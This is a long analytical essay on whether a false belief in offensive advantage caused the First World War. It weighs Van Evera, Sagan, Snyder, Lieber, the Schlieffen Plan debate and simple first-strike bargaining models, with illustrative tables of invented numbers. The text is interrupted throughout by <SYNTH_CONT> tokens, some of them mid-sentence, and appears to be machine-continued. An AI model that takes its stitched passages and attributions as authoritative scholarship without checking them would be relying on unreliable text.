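Between the wars, France came to plan only for defense, and as Sagan says, this left it unable to save its allies. In September 1938 Hitler needed most of his army to overcome Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions. By Christensen and Snyder's account, this would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west, against a German line with only 517 bunkers. The French did not attack. When they declared war over Poland a year later, the line had 11,283 bunkers and Czechoslovakia was gone. Christensen and Snyder say the French held back partly because they remembered the trenches and overrated defense.

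One of Christensen and Snyder's examples complicates this explanation. During the 1938 crisis, Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German line would be "a modernized Somme", but he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Gamelin seems to have adjusted his estimate to his audience, and Christensen and Snyder admit that the wish to pass the buck partly drove French assessments of defense. Commitments to allies could also have shaped military estimates before 1914, since leaders who had already decided to stand by an ally would have had reason to persuade themselves that attacking would work.

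The dates give each side some support. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, but both turned to offensive plans only in the last few years before the war, so the alliance alone cannot explain the change. But the alliance had not been very close for years. France gave Russia only tepid support over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia did the same for France over Morocco in 1911.

After that, the French decided that losing Russia was a greater danger than being dragged into a Balkan war. In the crisis of 1912 the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, scolded the Russian attaché for Russia's weak response to Austria-Hungary and told him, "we are ready". Even Christensen and Snyder attribute the change mainly to a French belief that war with Germany was close to inevitable, and treat the new offensive doctrine as a secondary cause. Their argument about belief in attack works better for Russia,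 where the general staff changed what it was willing to promise because it expected the war to be decided quickly.

### What remains of the charge of misperception

Sagan is right that an offensive plan does not prove that its planners misjudged warfare. Van Evera later granted that "offensive forces can be needed to defend allies", though he maintained that states imagine a strong offense more often than they face one. A better test of misjudgment is whether the attacks of August 1914 were a sensible way to help the allies they were meant to protect.

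Russia's attack on Austria-Hungary helped protect Serbia by forcing the Austrians to fight in Galicia while they were invading Serbia. The attack on East Prussia also had a reasonable purpose, but the Russians rushed it because they thought France might fall within weeks. If the Russian staff had trusted French defenses, it could have waited for its supply trains.

The French offensive in Alsace-Lorraine is harder to justify as help for Russia. Most of the German army was already marching west, and the French could have kept it occupied by defending. Russian planners had expected Germany to attack France first, so the German march west was foreseeable at the time.

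Germany's plan fits Sagan's explanation least well. To protect Austria-Hungary, Germany sent most of its army against France and left the Austrians to face most of the Russian army in the opening weeks. Christensen and Snyder observe that this made Germany more dependent on Austrian strength, and so more willing to take risks to preserve it. The elder Moltke's plan for a limited attack in the east and a fixed defense in the west would have helped Austria-Hungary more directly. It might also have kept France out of the war if the French had been unwilling to attack strong German positions.

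Schlieffen rejected that approach because he thought the French would break through fairly easily if most of the German army went east. Christensen and Snyder say a mistaken belief in attack is too simple an explanation for his plan, since he understood how trenches and railways helped a defender. They think he somewhat exaggerated Germany's power to attack and greatly exaggerated France's, so his worst error was to underrate Germany's defenses. Sagan can reply that Russia's slow mobilization was a good reason to deal with France first. But the same delay would have given Germany time to reinforce the Austrians before the Russian army was complete, so it does not explain why Germany had to attack in the west.

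## Lieber's objection: German leaders knew what war they were choosing

Germany's attack in the west is the hardest of the 1914 offensives to explain as help for an ally. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Keir Lieber (2007) argued that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". He thinks they provoked the war to dominate the continent, although they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody. His explanation does not depend on alliances or on any mistake about warfare.

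Lieber argues that the General Staff had no settled blueprint for a quick victory, and that it did not expect a short war or misunderstand modern weapons. He also argues that German leaders wanted dominance, and that they did not lose control of events in July or attack for fear that an enemy would strike first. In another abstract of the article, Schools History's *Lieber (2007) on new Primary Source materials*, he rejects the "cult of the offensive" and the "short-war illusion" by name.

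If Lieber is right, the second premise is false for Germany, and the third loses much of its support there. The first could still be true, because the Germans he describes understood how strong defense was. His claims cover only Germany, so they do not explain why the French and Russian armies also attacked.

Lieber was writing against defensive realism, a school associated with Jervis, Snyder and Van Evera. Defensive realists think that most states want security and often fight out of fear or misjudgment. Offensive realists think that a great power is safest when it dominates its neighbors, so it will try to dominate them when it can. According to *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a reader's summary of Lieber's article, he complained that defensive realists had built their theories on an outdated history of 1914. Historians had since found new documents, many in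 East German archives that opened after 1990.

### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

In the winter of 1905–06, as he was retiring, Schlieffen wrote a memorandum on a war against France. Seven-eighths of the German army would deploy between Metz and Aachen, swing through Belgium and the Netherlands, pass west of Paris and drive the French toward Switzerland. The remaining eighth would guard Lorraine. British bombs destroyed the army's other war plans in April 1945, but the German historian Gerhard Ritter found the drafts of this one and published them in 1956. For decades, historians had few other sources on German war planning.

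Terence Zuber, a former American army major, argued in 1999 that the memorandum had never been a war plan. He drew on war games and on a manuscript by a Major Dieckmann that summarized Schlieffen's planning up to 1904. In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, Zuber points out that the memorandum required 96 divisions, but Germany had 72 in 1906 and sent only 68 to the west in 1914. It also left East Prussia undefended, although German intelligence thought Russia could still send about 25 divisions against Germany. Zuber concludes that Schlieffen wrote it to show that the army was too small. The deployments Zuber gives for other years vary widely.

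| Plan | Divisions in the west | Divisions in the east |
|---|---|---|
| 1899, if Russia did not attack in strength | 58 | 10 |
| 1899, war on two fronts | 45 | 23 |
| 1900–01, war on two fronts | 24 | 44 |
| Memorandum of 1905–06 | 96 | 0 |

Zuber also describes Schlieffen's last war game, from November and December 1905, in which the Germans waited for the French and Russians to attack and then counterattacked with troops moved by rail. He thinks the story of an infallible plan came from retired officers, who used it after the war to blame the younger Moltke for the defeat on the Marne.

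Four historians replied to Zuber. Terence Holmes, who wrote four articles against him, agrees that the memorandum was for a war against France alone but considers it a real plan for that war. In 2009 he answered the objection about missing divisions in an article subtitled "The Verifiable Army of the Schlieffen Plan". Robert Foley argues that the plan fitted the circumstances of 1905, when defeat and revolution had left Russia too weak to threaten Germany. On this view, leaving the eastern front almost empty was a reasonable risk that year.

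Annika Mombauer put more weight on what Moltke did with the plan. He changed it but still meant to attack France through neutral Belgium. Gerhard Gross looked for new documents, and Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross (2014) print German deployment plans from 1893 to 1914 in *The Schlieffen Plan*. They also mention a second memorandum, from December 1912, in which Schlieffen considered a war against both France and Russia and still wanted to send the right wing through the Netherlands. He had been retired for almost seven years by then, so the memorandum is evidence of his own views and not of the army's plans.

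Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) reports that much of the historical profession rejected Zuber's interpretation, although the dispute brought new sources to light. Zuber's critics accept some of what he says about the retired officers. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* names General Wilhelm Groener as the main creator of the "Schlieffen myth".

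Lieber does not need Zuber's more extreme conclusion. He needs to show only that Germany did not go to war relying on a plan for certain victory, and many of Zuber's opponents would agree with that. But Zuber's evidence presents two problems for Lieber. In the war game of 1905, the German counterattacks destroyed two Russian armies and surrounded the main French force within 42 days. An officer who set up that game may have wanted to let the enemy attack first, but he still imagined a quick decision. And in August 1914 the Germans attacked Liège within days, which is hard to reconcile with Zuber's view that they intended to wait for a French offensive.

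The quarrel was bitter partly because it also concerned war guilt. Vlasov, in *"Schlieffen Plan" Debate*, notes that the revisionists were questioning both the traditional account of Germany's war planning and Germany's chief responsibility for the war. Lieber uses the same research to argue that Germany started the war on purpose. The research is compatible with his argument, because a government can plan a war of aggression without a fixed timetable for winning it.

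### How long did the General Staff expect the war to last?

Lieber's second claim depends heavily on Stig Förster's 1995 article on the General Staff and the "illusion of the short war". Förster used senior officers' letters, speeches and internal papers to argue that the General Staff's belief in a short war was largely a myth.

The best-known warning came from the elder Moltke, who told the Reichstag in May 1890 that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. He considered another quick victory over France extremely unlikely. Germany had mobilized faster than France in 1870, but by 1890 other countries had the railways to mobilize quickly too.

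The speech shows that a German officer could foresee a long war 24 years before it began, and that anyone who read a newspaper could learn of his view. But Moltke had left the General Staff in 1888. His successors disagreed with him on strategy, and they might not have shared his expectation of a long war.

The opinion of the elder Moltke's nephew matters more, because he was chief of staff in 1914. In 1905, before he took that post, the younger Moltke told the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Stein concludes that he continued to doubt that a war would be short and eventually became convinced that it would be long, whatever happened to the plan he had inherited.

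Moltke's actions are better evidence than his words, because some of them required sacrifices. Schlieffen had wanted to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke left the Dutch neutral so that Germany could keep importing goods through their ports if Britain imposed a blockade. A general who expected to win in six weeks would have had little reason to worry about imports. Moltke also tried to stockpile supplies for the long term, and from the end of 1912 he demanded a much larger army, partly because he expected a war of attrition.

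Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands also left the German armies a narrower corridor, so they had to capture the fortress at Liège at once. His realistic expectation of a long war therefore helped create the clearest first-move advantage of 1914, which made the first days of mobilization more dangerous.

Other Germans were more optimistic. By Stein's account, Schlieffen was convinced France could be beaten in a few weeks, and many of his students on the General Staff agreed that a war between armies of millions had to be short. So did officials in the Prussian War Ministry, who thought modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. The ministry controlled supplies and blocked Moltke's stockpiles. The four-week forecast the Bavarian envoy reported in July fits their view.

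That forecast does not necessarily contradict Moltke's doubts, since Germany might have beaten the French army in a month and then had to fight Russia and Britain for years. Officers may also have sounded more confident with the envoy than they did in private. But Lieber's statement that German leaders knew the war would be long is too broad. Moltke probably expected a long war, but the ministry that had to prepare for one did not.

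### Planning a short war while fearing a long one

Schlieffen argued in 1909 that Germany had to win quickly because it could not afford a long war. A country could not, he wrote, "pursue a strategy of attrition if maintaining millions requires billions". Stein finds similar reasoning throughout the army. All sides agreed that the next war would be terribly destructive and inferred that they had to shorten it with the most powerful offensive possible. Understanding modern firepower better could therefore make an officer keener to attack.

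An early offensive could also be useful in a long war. *The New History of World War I and What it Means* describes Förster's account, in which German planners wanted to gain as much ground as they could before the fighting turned into attrition. If France collapsed, Germany could turn east. Otherwise, Germany would hold Belgian and French territory, with its mines and factories, and the Allies would have to attack to recover it, which is roughly what happened. The plan could make sense even to someone who understood the power of defense, because Germany would be defending the land once it had seized it.

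The rest of German planning, however, was poor preparation for a long war. Stein describes serious flaws in economic planning, no coordination between the army and navy, and weak coordination with Austria-Hungary. Only the Kaiser had authority over all these matters, and he was not up to the job. Moltke's fears of a long war had little influence on the people who would have had to pay for one.

Stein accepts much of Lieber's evidence and writes that Germans had no great illusions about what the war would be like. But he also says that a true "cult of the offensive" took hold in Germany and the other European armies. German officers disagreed about how long the war would last but agreed on the need for a strong offensive. This supports a narrower version of Van Evera's second premise. Most German officers believed that Germany had to attack, though some of them doubted that this would win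 the war.

### Control of events and fear of a first blow

Lieber bases his third claim on the diplomatic and military record of the crisis. He argues that by 1911 or 1912 Germany was nearly certain that Britain would join a continental war, so its request for British neutrality in late July was not a serious attempt to avoid one. German officers welcomed the news of Russian mobilization because it would make the war look defensive to the public. Germany had begun preparing for war before Russia mobilized, and civilian leaders agreed with the generals that war was inevitable and that 1914 was a favorable time for it.

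Some of this evidence is weaker than Lieber's argument requires. The General Staff included Britain in its planning from 1905, but planners also prepare for events they consider merely possible. On the night of 29 July, after Grey had warned that Britain could not stay out if France was involved, Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to accept mediation. If he had expected Britain to fight all along, he had little reason to change course then, unless he was doing it for show. Historians disagree about whether his appeal was sincere.

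On 1 August a report from London suggested that Britain would remain neutral and keep France out of the war. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that he could not improvise a deployment of that size. In 1913 he had cancelled the army's plan for a main deployment against Russia, so Germany had no prepared way to fight Russia without attacking France first. The question lapsed within hours, when the report turned out to be wrong.

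This was a loss of control in a limited sense, since the Kaiser wanted an option that his army had given up a year earlier. But Stein notes that Germany's political leaders had approved the army's planning and accepted its authority in such matters, except for the details of the Liège attack. So they had mostly given up control before the crisis.

Lieber's denial of preemption also conflicts less with Van Evera's argument than it seems to. Lieber says that fear that their enemies would move first did not cause the Germans to attack. Van Evera's main German example is Liège, where the motive was advantage rather than fear. Even if fear of a first blow played little part in the German decision for war, the plan may still have forced the army to hurry once that decision was made. The fears of delay in Paris and St. Petersburg are a separate matter, which German documents cannot settle.

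### Is a gamble on a doubtful victory a mistake?

Snyder replied to Lieber the following year in *International Security*, which printed the reply and Lieber's answer together as *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Much of Lieber's evidence would not have surprised readers of Snyder's 1984 work, in which the planners knew the Schlieffen Plan's weaknesses but talked themselves into it.

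Lieber and Snyder therefore agree about many of the facts but disagree about what counts as misjudgment. Lieber argues that a general who knows the war will probably be long has not misjudged it. Snyder's work supports the reply that a general may know the risks in detail and still overestimate his chances or refuse to consider a safer plan.

Moltke seems to have been a general of this kind. The Spectator (1997) describes him as afraid of "risking all on a single throw", yet by 1914 urging that gamble because its chances of success were shrinking. Whether a worsening chance is a good reason to act depends on how likely success is now, how bad failure would be, and how likely the war is to come anyway.

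In an invented example, peace is worth 0 to Germany, a quick victory +1 and a long war −2. If the chance of a quick victory is *p*, a war is worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. Waiting is worth the value of a later war multiplied by the chance of that war. Germany should fight now only if it thinks a later war is likely enough.

| What leaders believe | Value of war now | Value of war later | Fighting now looks better if the chance of a later war is above |
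|---|---|---|---|
| A 40% chance of quick victory now, 10% later | −0.8 | −1.7 | 47% |
| A 10% chance of quick victory now, 5% later | −1.7 | −1.85 | 92% |
| A 10% chance at either time, but a long war would be twice as bad later | −1.7 | −3.5 | 49% |

The leaders in the first row give the gamble only a 40 percent chance of success, but they still prefer war now if they think a later war is about as likely as not. If the true chance is 10 percent, as in the second row, they should fight only if they are almost certain that war is coming. A moderate overestimate of the power of attack can therefore cause a war even among people who expect it to be long. Förster's evidence rules out a confident belief in quick victory, at least for Moltke, but is consistent with a moderate overestimate.

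The third row supports Lieber. The leaders it describes don't expect a quick victory and think the chances of one will never change. They want to fight early because they expect Russia to be a stronger opponent in a long war later. Bethmann Hollweg recalled that the generals advised fighting while Germany could still avoid defeat. That advice fits this row at least as well as the first, because it suggests worry about losing rather than an expectation of winning in six weeks.

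Preventive motives therefore support Van Evera's thesis if the Germans feared that Russia would overrun them, but not if they feared it would wear them down. German leaders used language that fits both fears, and some probably felt both.

In all three rows, the decision also depends on how likely a later war seems. German leaders kept saying that war was inevitable, but Stephen Schuker denies that they had good grounds for it. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, he says that, to avert largely hypothetical dangers, they took steps they knew could destroy civilization. *What can International Relations Theory learn from the origins of World War* offers a more general explanation, that the leaders of 1914 tended to exaggerate their constraints. If Schuker is right, the Germans' serious mistake was about Russia's intentions, not about machine guns. A belief that attack had the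 advantage could have contributed to it, since neighbors look more threatening when conquest seems easy, but so could ordinary suspicion.

### What Germany wanted

Lieber's fourth claim, that Germany sought to dominate Europe, has the least direct support. It revives a central part of Fritz Fischer's argument, although Fischer lacked evidence for many of his claims about German ambitions, according to the 2021 summary of Lieber's article. Fischer's most famous document is a list of war aims that Bethmann Hollweg approved in September 1914. The aims included permanently weakening France, making Belgium dependent on Germany, pushing Russia back from the German frontier and creating a German-led economic bloc in central Europe. But the list dates from the sixth week of the war, when German armies had come close to Paris. It shows what the government hoped to gain once the war had begun, and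 those gains might not have been its reason for going to war.

Later research has not produced agreement on Lieber's view. Mombauer (2015), in *Guilt or Responsibility*, describes how historians writing around the 2014 centenary scrutinized Serbia and the Entente more than at any time since the years just after the war. Many of them wanted to explain the crisis as an international event rather than the work of one government. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* calls each consensus in this debate fragile and short-lived. The history that was new in 2007 is therefore a weak basis for a final verdict on German aims.

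Van Evera claims that his argument holds under either verdict. That claim is easy to defend if Germany mainly wanted security, since strong defenses would have provided that security without a war.

A German bid for dominance is harder for Van Evera to explain, but how much it weakens his argument depends on why Germany wanted to dominate. Offensive realists say that great powers seek dominance because it makes them safe. If defense was as strong as Van Evera believes, though, Germany could have been safe without dominating anyone. Leaders who thought that only control of the continent would protect them were then making the mistake he describes, even if they knew how bloody the war would be. On this reading, Lieber describes German policy differently, but the policy still rested on that mistake.

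If Germany wanted dominance for wealth or prestige, the belief in attack becomes less important, because it could have made the goal look attainable but would not have supplied the motive. Van Evera has other explanations for such a motive. In his 1985 article *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914*, he lists six misperceptions that he thinks were common in Europe before the war: Europeans overrated attack, exaggerated the hostility of their neighbors, exaggerated the economic value of empire, exaggerated the effect of threats, thought war was beneficial in itself, and believed a mythical version of their national history. A Germany misled by most of these might well have tried to conquer its neighbors. But the cult of the offensive would then be one error among six, which is a weaker claim than calling it a principal cause of the war.

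Moltke is a problem for Van Evera's thesis on either view of German aims. In its stronger version, leaders who understood the power of defense would have let the crisis pass. Moltke expected a long and exhausting war, so he already understood much of what Van Evera thinks would have kept the peace, yet he pressed for war anyway. He may still have overrated his chance of a quick victory, and he certainly thought that Germany's position was getting worse.

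## When a false belief in moving first is dangerous

Moltke pressed for war in 1914 without much faith in a quick victory, so a government can choose war without badly overrating attack. Governments can also overrate attack without going to war. During the Cold War, each superpower feared that the other could destroy its nuclear forces by surprise, and both secretly prepared to launch on warning, yet they never fought each other. A false belief in moving first is therefore dangerous only under some conditions, which a small calculation helps to find.

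### How afraid a government must be before it moves

Two states are in a crisis, and each can wait or move first. If both wait, there is peace and neither loses anything. In a war, a state loses *a* if it moves first and a larger amount, *b*, if its rival strikes first. If a government thinks its rival will move with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* × *b* if it waits and *a* if it moves. The government does better to move when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

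Suppose a government would actually lose 90 in a war if it moved first and 100 if the enemy did. War is terrible either way, and moving first reduces the loss by only a tenth. The threshold is 0.9, so the government should wait unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming. But if its generals persuade it that a sudden blow would cripple the enemy and reduce its own loss to 40, the threshold falls to 0.4.

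A government that puts the chance of attack at 0.5 expects to lose 50 by waiting. If it knows that it would lose 90 by attacking first, it waits. If it believes its generals, who put that loss at 40, it attacks and loses 90. The false belief changes the decision only when the government puts the chance of attack between 0.4 and 0.9. Below that range it would wait even if it believed its generals, and above it the government would attack even if it knew the truth.

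The threshold also determines how well a government can withstand a false alarm. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), names three wars that false alarms helped to start. Carthage began its second war with Rome in 218 BC partly to forestall a Roman attack that was not coming. France mobilized in 1870 after false word that Prussia had mobilized, and mistaken reports of German mobilization influenced Russia in 1914. If such a report raises suspicion from 0.2 to 0.5, a government with a threshold of 0.9 can wait for the correction, but one with a threshold of 0.4 cannot.

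The numbers are invented and the model is crude. Each government chooses once, without talking to the other. Moving always means war, so nobody can mobilize as a warning. Victory brings no gains, and a government that moves first suffers the same losses whether or not its rival was about to attack. If both sides wait, peace lasts, so the model leaves out preventive war. It also keeps suspicion fixed, although in a real crisis one side's preparations alarm the other.

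Leaders can underestimate the drawbacks of moving first even when their military estimates are sound. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera adds a political penalty to the three factors he had named in 1984, because a state that strikes first frightens neutrals and enrages its victim. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded as a naval operation, but Japanese leaders had expected a display of military skill to intimidate the Americans, and it enraged them instead. A planner who counts only the ships he can sink leaves out this penalty, so he will put the drawbacks at a figure like 40 when the true one is 90.

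### Who holds the belief, and what they build on it

If both sides overrate the advantage of moving first, each has to worry that the other will attack out of fear as well as ambition. Suppose each government sees a 0.3 chance that its rival wants war anyway, which is below the mistaken threshold of 0.4 for attacking. If it also sees a 0.2 chance that an otherwise peaceful rival will attack out of fear, it puts the total chance of an attack at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, and attacks first. With the true threshold of 0.9, the added fear would not have changed its decision.

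Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which "he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must". Van Evera searched history for it and found one weak instance. Governments often expect an attack, he says, but they rarely imagine that the other side might attack because it fears them. This prevents Schelling's spiral but does not make governments much safer, because a government that mistakes a frightened rival's preparations for aggression still becomes more suspicious.

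A government that knows the truth about moving first may face a rival that does not. The government's own threshold for preempting stays at 0.9, so it can wait even if it sees a 0.7 chance of attack, and preempting would save it at most 10. It would do better to reduce the rival's suspicion below 0.4, for example by keeping its forces visibly unready, or to explain to the rival why an attack would fail.

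A state can correct a rival's false belief only if it knows what the rival believes. But a state that plans to move first hides its plans to keep the attack a surprise, which also hides the mistakes behind them. Frederick the Great of Prussia attacked Austria in 1740 in the false hope that other states would help him divide up its territory. Those states could not correct him because he hid the plan from them. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel planned their attack on Egypt in such secrecy that they left out their own top diplomats, and they badly underestimated American opposition. Van Evera thinks they would have dropped the plan if they had foreseen that opposition.

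Plans built on a false belief in moving first can make that belief partly true. Germany needed to reach Liège quickly because it planned to attack through Belgium, and other armies have exposed themselves by moving forward. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong fortifications into newly seized territory. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, says this left the army better placed to attack Germany but far more vulnerable to a German attack. If such a deployment raises the loss from being struck first from 100 to 180, while the loss from moving first stays at 90, the threshold falls to 0.5. Generals who then learned the truth about attack would still be in a hurry because their army would already be in a vulnerable position, so they would have needed to learn it when they drew up the plan.

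A belief in attack could also make governments more careful, since a war they expect to be decisive might destroy them. Van Evera attributes this argument to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a conference paper by the political scientist James Fearon, later revised as Fearon (1997). In the model, if leaders overestimate the cost of any war by 100, the costs become 190 and 200, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If they instead think both costs are double what they really are, the threshold stays at 0.9. Fear of ruin might also keep leaders from starting quarrels.

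| What the government faces or believes | Cost of moving first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Moving first looks cheap | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Its own plans have left it exposed | 90 | 180 | 0.5 |
| Any war looks ruinous | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |

Van Evera accepts the logic of the caution argument but finds very few leaders who reasoned that way. Caution can also go wrong. In 1941 Stalin left his border fortifications unmanned to avoid provoking Hitler, which made the German invasion easier. Underrating attack can also be dangerous, as the French showed when they stayed behind their defenses in 1938.

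### How a first-strike advantage shrinks the room for a bargain

Neither state in the threshold model wants to attack a rival that is certain to wait, which makes their problem a version of Rousseau's stag hunt. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), finds it far-fetched that two governments would go to war over a problem like this, because they could solve it by talking. He is right if each government already knows that the other prefers peace. But governments are usually suspicious partly because they are unsure what their rivals want, and a promise not to attack would not remove that doubt, because a rival planning an attack would make the same promise.

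Fearon's account begins with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. They cannot build trust through repeated dealings either, because a man shot in the back would be dead and unable to respond.

To apply this to states, suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest. A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if B does, and the damage from war is *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A can expect *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> from attacking first, so it will keep a deal only if *x* is at least that large. B can expect 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub> from attacking first, so it will keep a deal only if *x* is no more than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.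 The range of deals that both will keep therefore has width *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> − (*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>). It widens as the damage from war increases and narrows as the first-strike advantage, *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>, increases.

The following figures are invented and set each side's cost of war at 0.2.

| A's chance of winning if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Shares for A that both sides will accept |
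|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Only 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | None |

Even in the last row, an equal split would leave both sides better off than a war, because a war would waste a combined 0.4. But whichever side struck first could expect 0.55, more than the 0.5 it would get from the split, so neither could rely on the other to keep the agreement.

The arithmetic is the same if leaders only imagine the advantage. If just one side is mistaken, a deal is still possible in principle. Suppose A believes the last row and B knows that the first row is true. A wants at least 0.55 and B will let it have up to 0.7, so B could avoid war by offering 0.6. But that would leave B with 0.4, and A thinks B could get 0.55 by striking first, so A will expect B to break the deal and attack. The deal works only if B can convince A that it does not share A's belief.

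Fearon points out that "offensive advantage" can have other meanings. If attacking only reduces the attacker's losses from war, the bargaining range narrows, but no new problem of trust arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mainly about survival may find war less attractive, and the range can widen, which is the formal basis for the caution argument.

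He doubts that leaders in 1914 thought they were in a situation like the one in the last row. They had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, they began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis, and even then they worried that doing so would hurt them politically. In his view, the belief in a first-strike advantage narrowed the range of possible deals, so a few threatening steps were enough to commit both sides to war. Such a false belief makes an existing quarrel harder to settle, and it matters most when the disputed thing is hard to divide or when each side is hiding its strength.

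### Van Evera's tests

In a 1998 article, Van Evera tests whether wars are more common when conquest is easy or when leaders think it is. He rates Europe's great powers over two centuries, using his broader definition of the offense-defense balance, which counts diplomacy as well as arms.

| Period | Whom conditions favored | Whom leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
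| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the real offense-defense balance and very tightly with the believed one. But the two differ in only one row of his table, 1890 to 1918, so the evidence that false beliefs cause wars comes from World War I, which the theory was designed to explain. Europe's great powers also did not fight one another for the first 24 years of that period. Van Evera estimated the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened, and he calls the data "rather sketchy".

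Van Evera's other two tests provide less evidence about false beliefs. In ancient China, attackers had a real advantage, because mass infantry and better siege engines made conquest easier between 722 and 221 BC. War became more frequent and more brutal, and the number of states fell from about two hundred to one. The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in two hundred years, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Van Evera admits that its democracy or its distance from rivals might explain this equally well.

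He also claims that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real". Since 1789, no great power has permanently lost its independence, and unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice, when France fell in 1870 and 1940. By his count, great powers that had provoked their attackers were overrun six times. These figures suggest that great powers exaggerated their danger, but do not prove it. States that felt threatened built armies and found allies, which may be why some survived.

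In *Causes of War*, Van Evera finds a substantial first-move advantage in perhaps four wars: Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, China's attack on American forces in Korea in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Most other surprise attacks gained little or brought new enemies into the war. He also studies 1914, 1950 and 1967 closely to see whether leaders behaved differently when they thought moving first would give them an advantage.

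The Korean case shows the change most clearly. In October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur hurried north toward the Chinese border with his army split in two and strung out along mountain roads. China had openly warned the Americans to stay out of North Korea and was planning a defensive line. When Mao saw how exposed MacArthur was, he switched to planning a surprise attack, and the warnings almost stopped. Chinese troops broke off contact and released 27 wounded prisoners to suggest that they were short of supplies and retreating. They then attacked in force on 26 November. To make its threat convincing, China would have had to give up the surprise that made its attack dangerous.

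Van Evera considers this kind of concealment the most serious danger of a first-move advantage, worse than the fear of being attacked. The logic should also hold for an imagined advantage, since leaders can act only on what they believe. But the Chinese were right about their advantage, and so were the Israelis in 1967, whose first strike destroyed 66 percent of Egypt's air force. That leaves 1914 as the only one of the three cases that involves a false belief. All three ended in war, so we cannot learn from them how often leaders believed in a first-move advantage and kept the peace. Even in these cases, leaders who believed in the advantage did not always hurry. Israel waited three weeks before attacking and spent one of them seeking American approval.

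### How often states preempt

In a 1995 article in *International Security* subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Van Evera chose the same three wars as his tests. He counts seven wars since 1740 by adding the War of the Austrian Succession, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940, and the Middle Eastern wars of 1956 and 1973. His standard is looser, because he includes wars in which a state hid its plans or seized an opportunity without fearing an imminent attack.

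*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a later survey of 79 major interstate wars, estimates that 29 percent, or about 23, were preemptive, preventive or both. If Reiter's count of preemptive wars is roughly right, most of these must have been preventive.

Reiter's count is strong evidence that Europe's path to war in 1914 was not typical, but weaker evidence about how dangerous belief in a decisive first move is when leaders do hold it. Three wars would be many if leaders had held the belief in only five crises and few if they had held it in five hundred, and nobody has counted those crises. Van Evera says that measuring real and perceived first-move advantages across history would take many years. The size of the wars also matters, since one of Reiter's three killed millions of people.

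Statistical studies of the wider theory have produced different results. Karen Ruth Adams reported in 2003 that great powers were attacked and conquered more often in periods when military technology favored offense. In 2005, Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney found little support for the claim that an offensive advantage makes disputes and wars more likely. The results depend on how scholars classify each period, and they disagree about this. Such studies also provide little evidence about false beliefs, because they rate the military conditions of an era, not what the leaders in a particular crisis thought.

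### Slower routes to war

A false belief in moving first can lead to war even if no one strikes preemptively. A government that overrates attack thinks it needs more troops to be safe, and it wants them ready at once because it expects the first battles to be decisive. In 1913 Joffre argued for a larger standing army because he thought the war would be decided before France mobilized its reservists. Governments also become more secretive, so each plans for the worst. Each then buys more offensive weapons, which its neighbors see as a sign of aggressive intent.

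An arms race of this kind rarely leaves the two sides level. The side that is ahead can see that its lead will end, and it may decide to fight before then. Historians would classify that war as preventive, so it would not appear in a count of preemptive wars like Reiter's, even though the belief in attack helped to start the arms race and made the lead look worth using.

Powell (2006), extending Fearon's work, argues that preemptive and preventive wars have the same basic cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that lets its rival strike first may lose much of its strength overnight, while a state whose rival is rearming loses it over several years. In both cases, the stronger state might accept a fair deal today, but its rival cannot promise to honor the deal once power has shifted. A false belief in the advantage of attacking first makes both losses look larger than they are.

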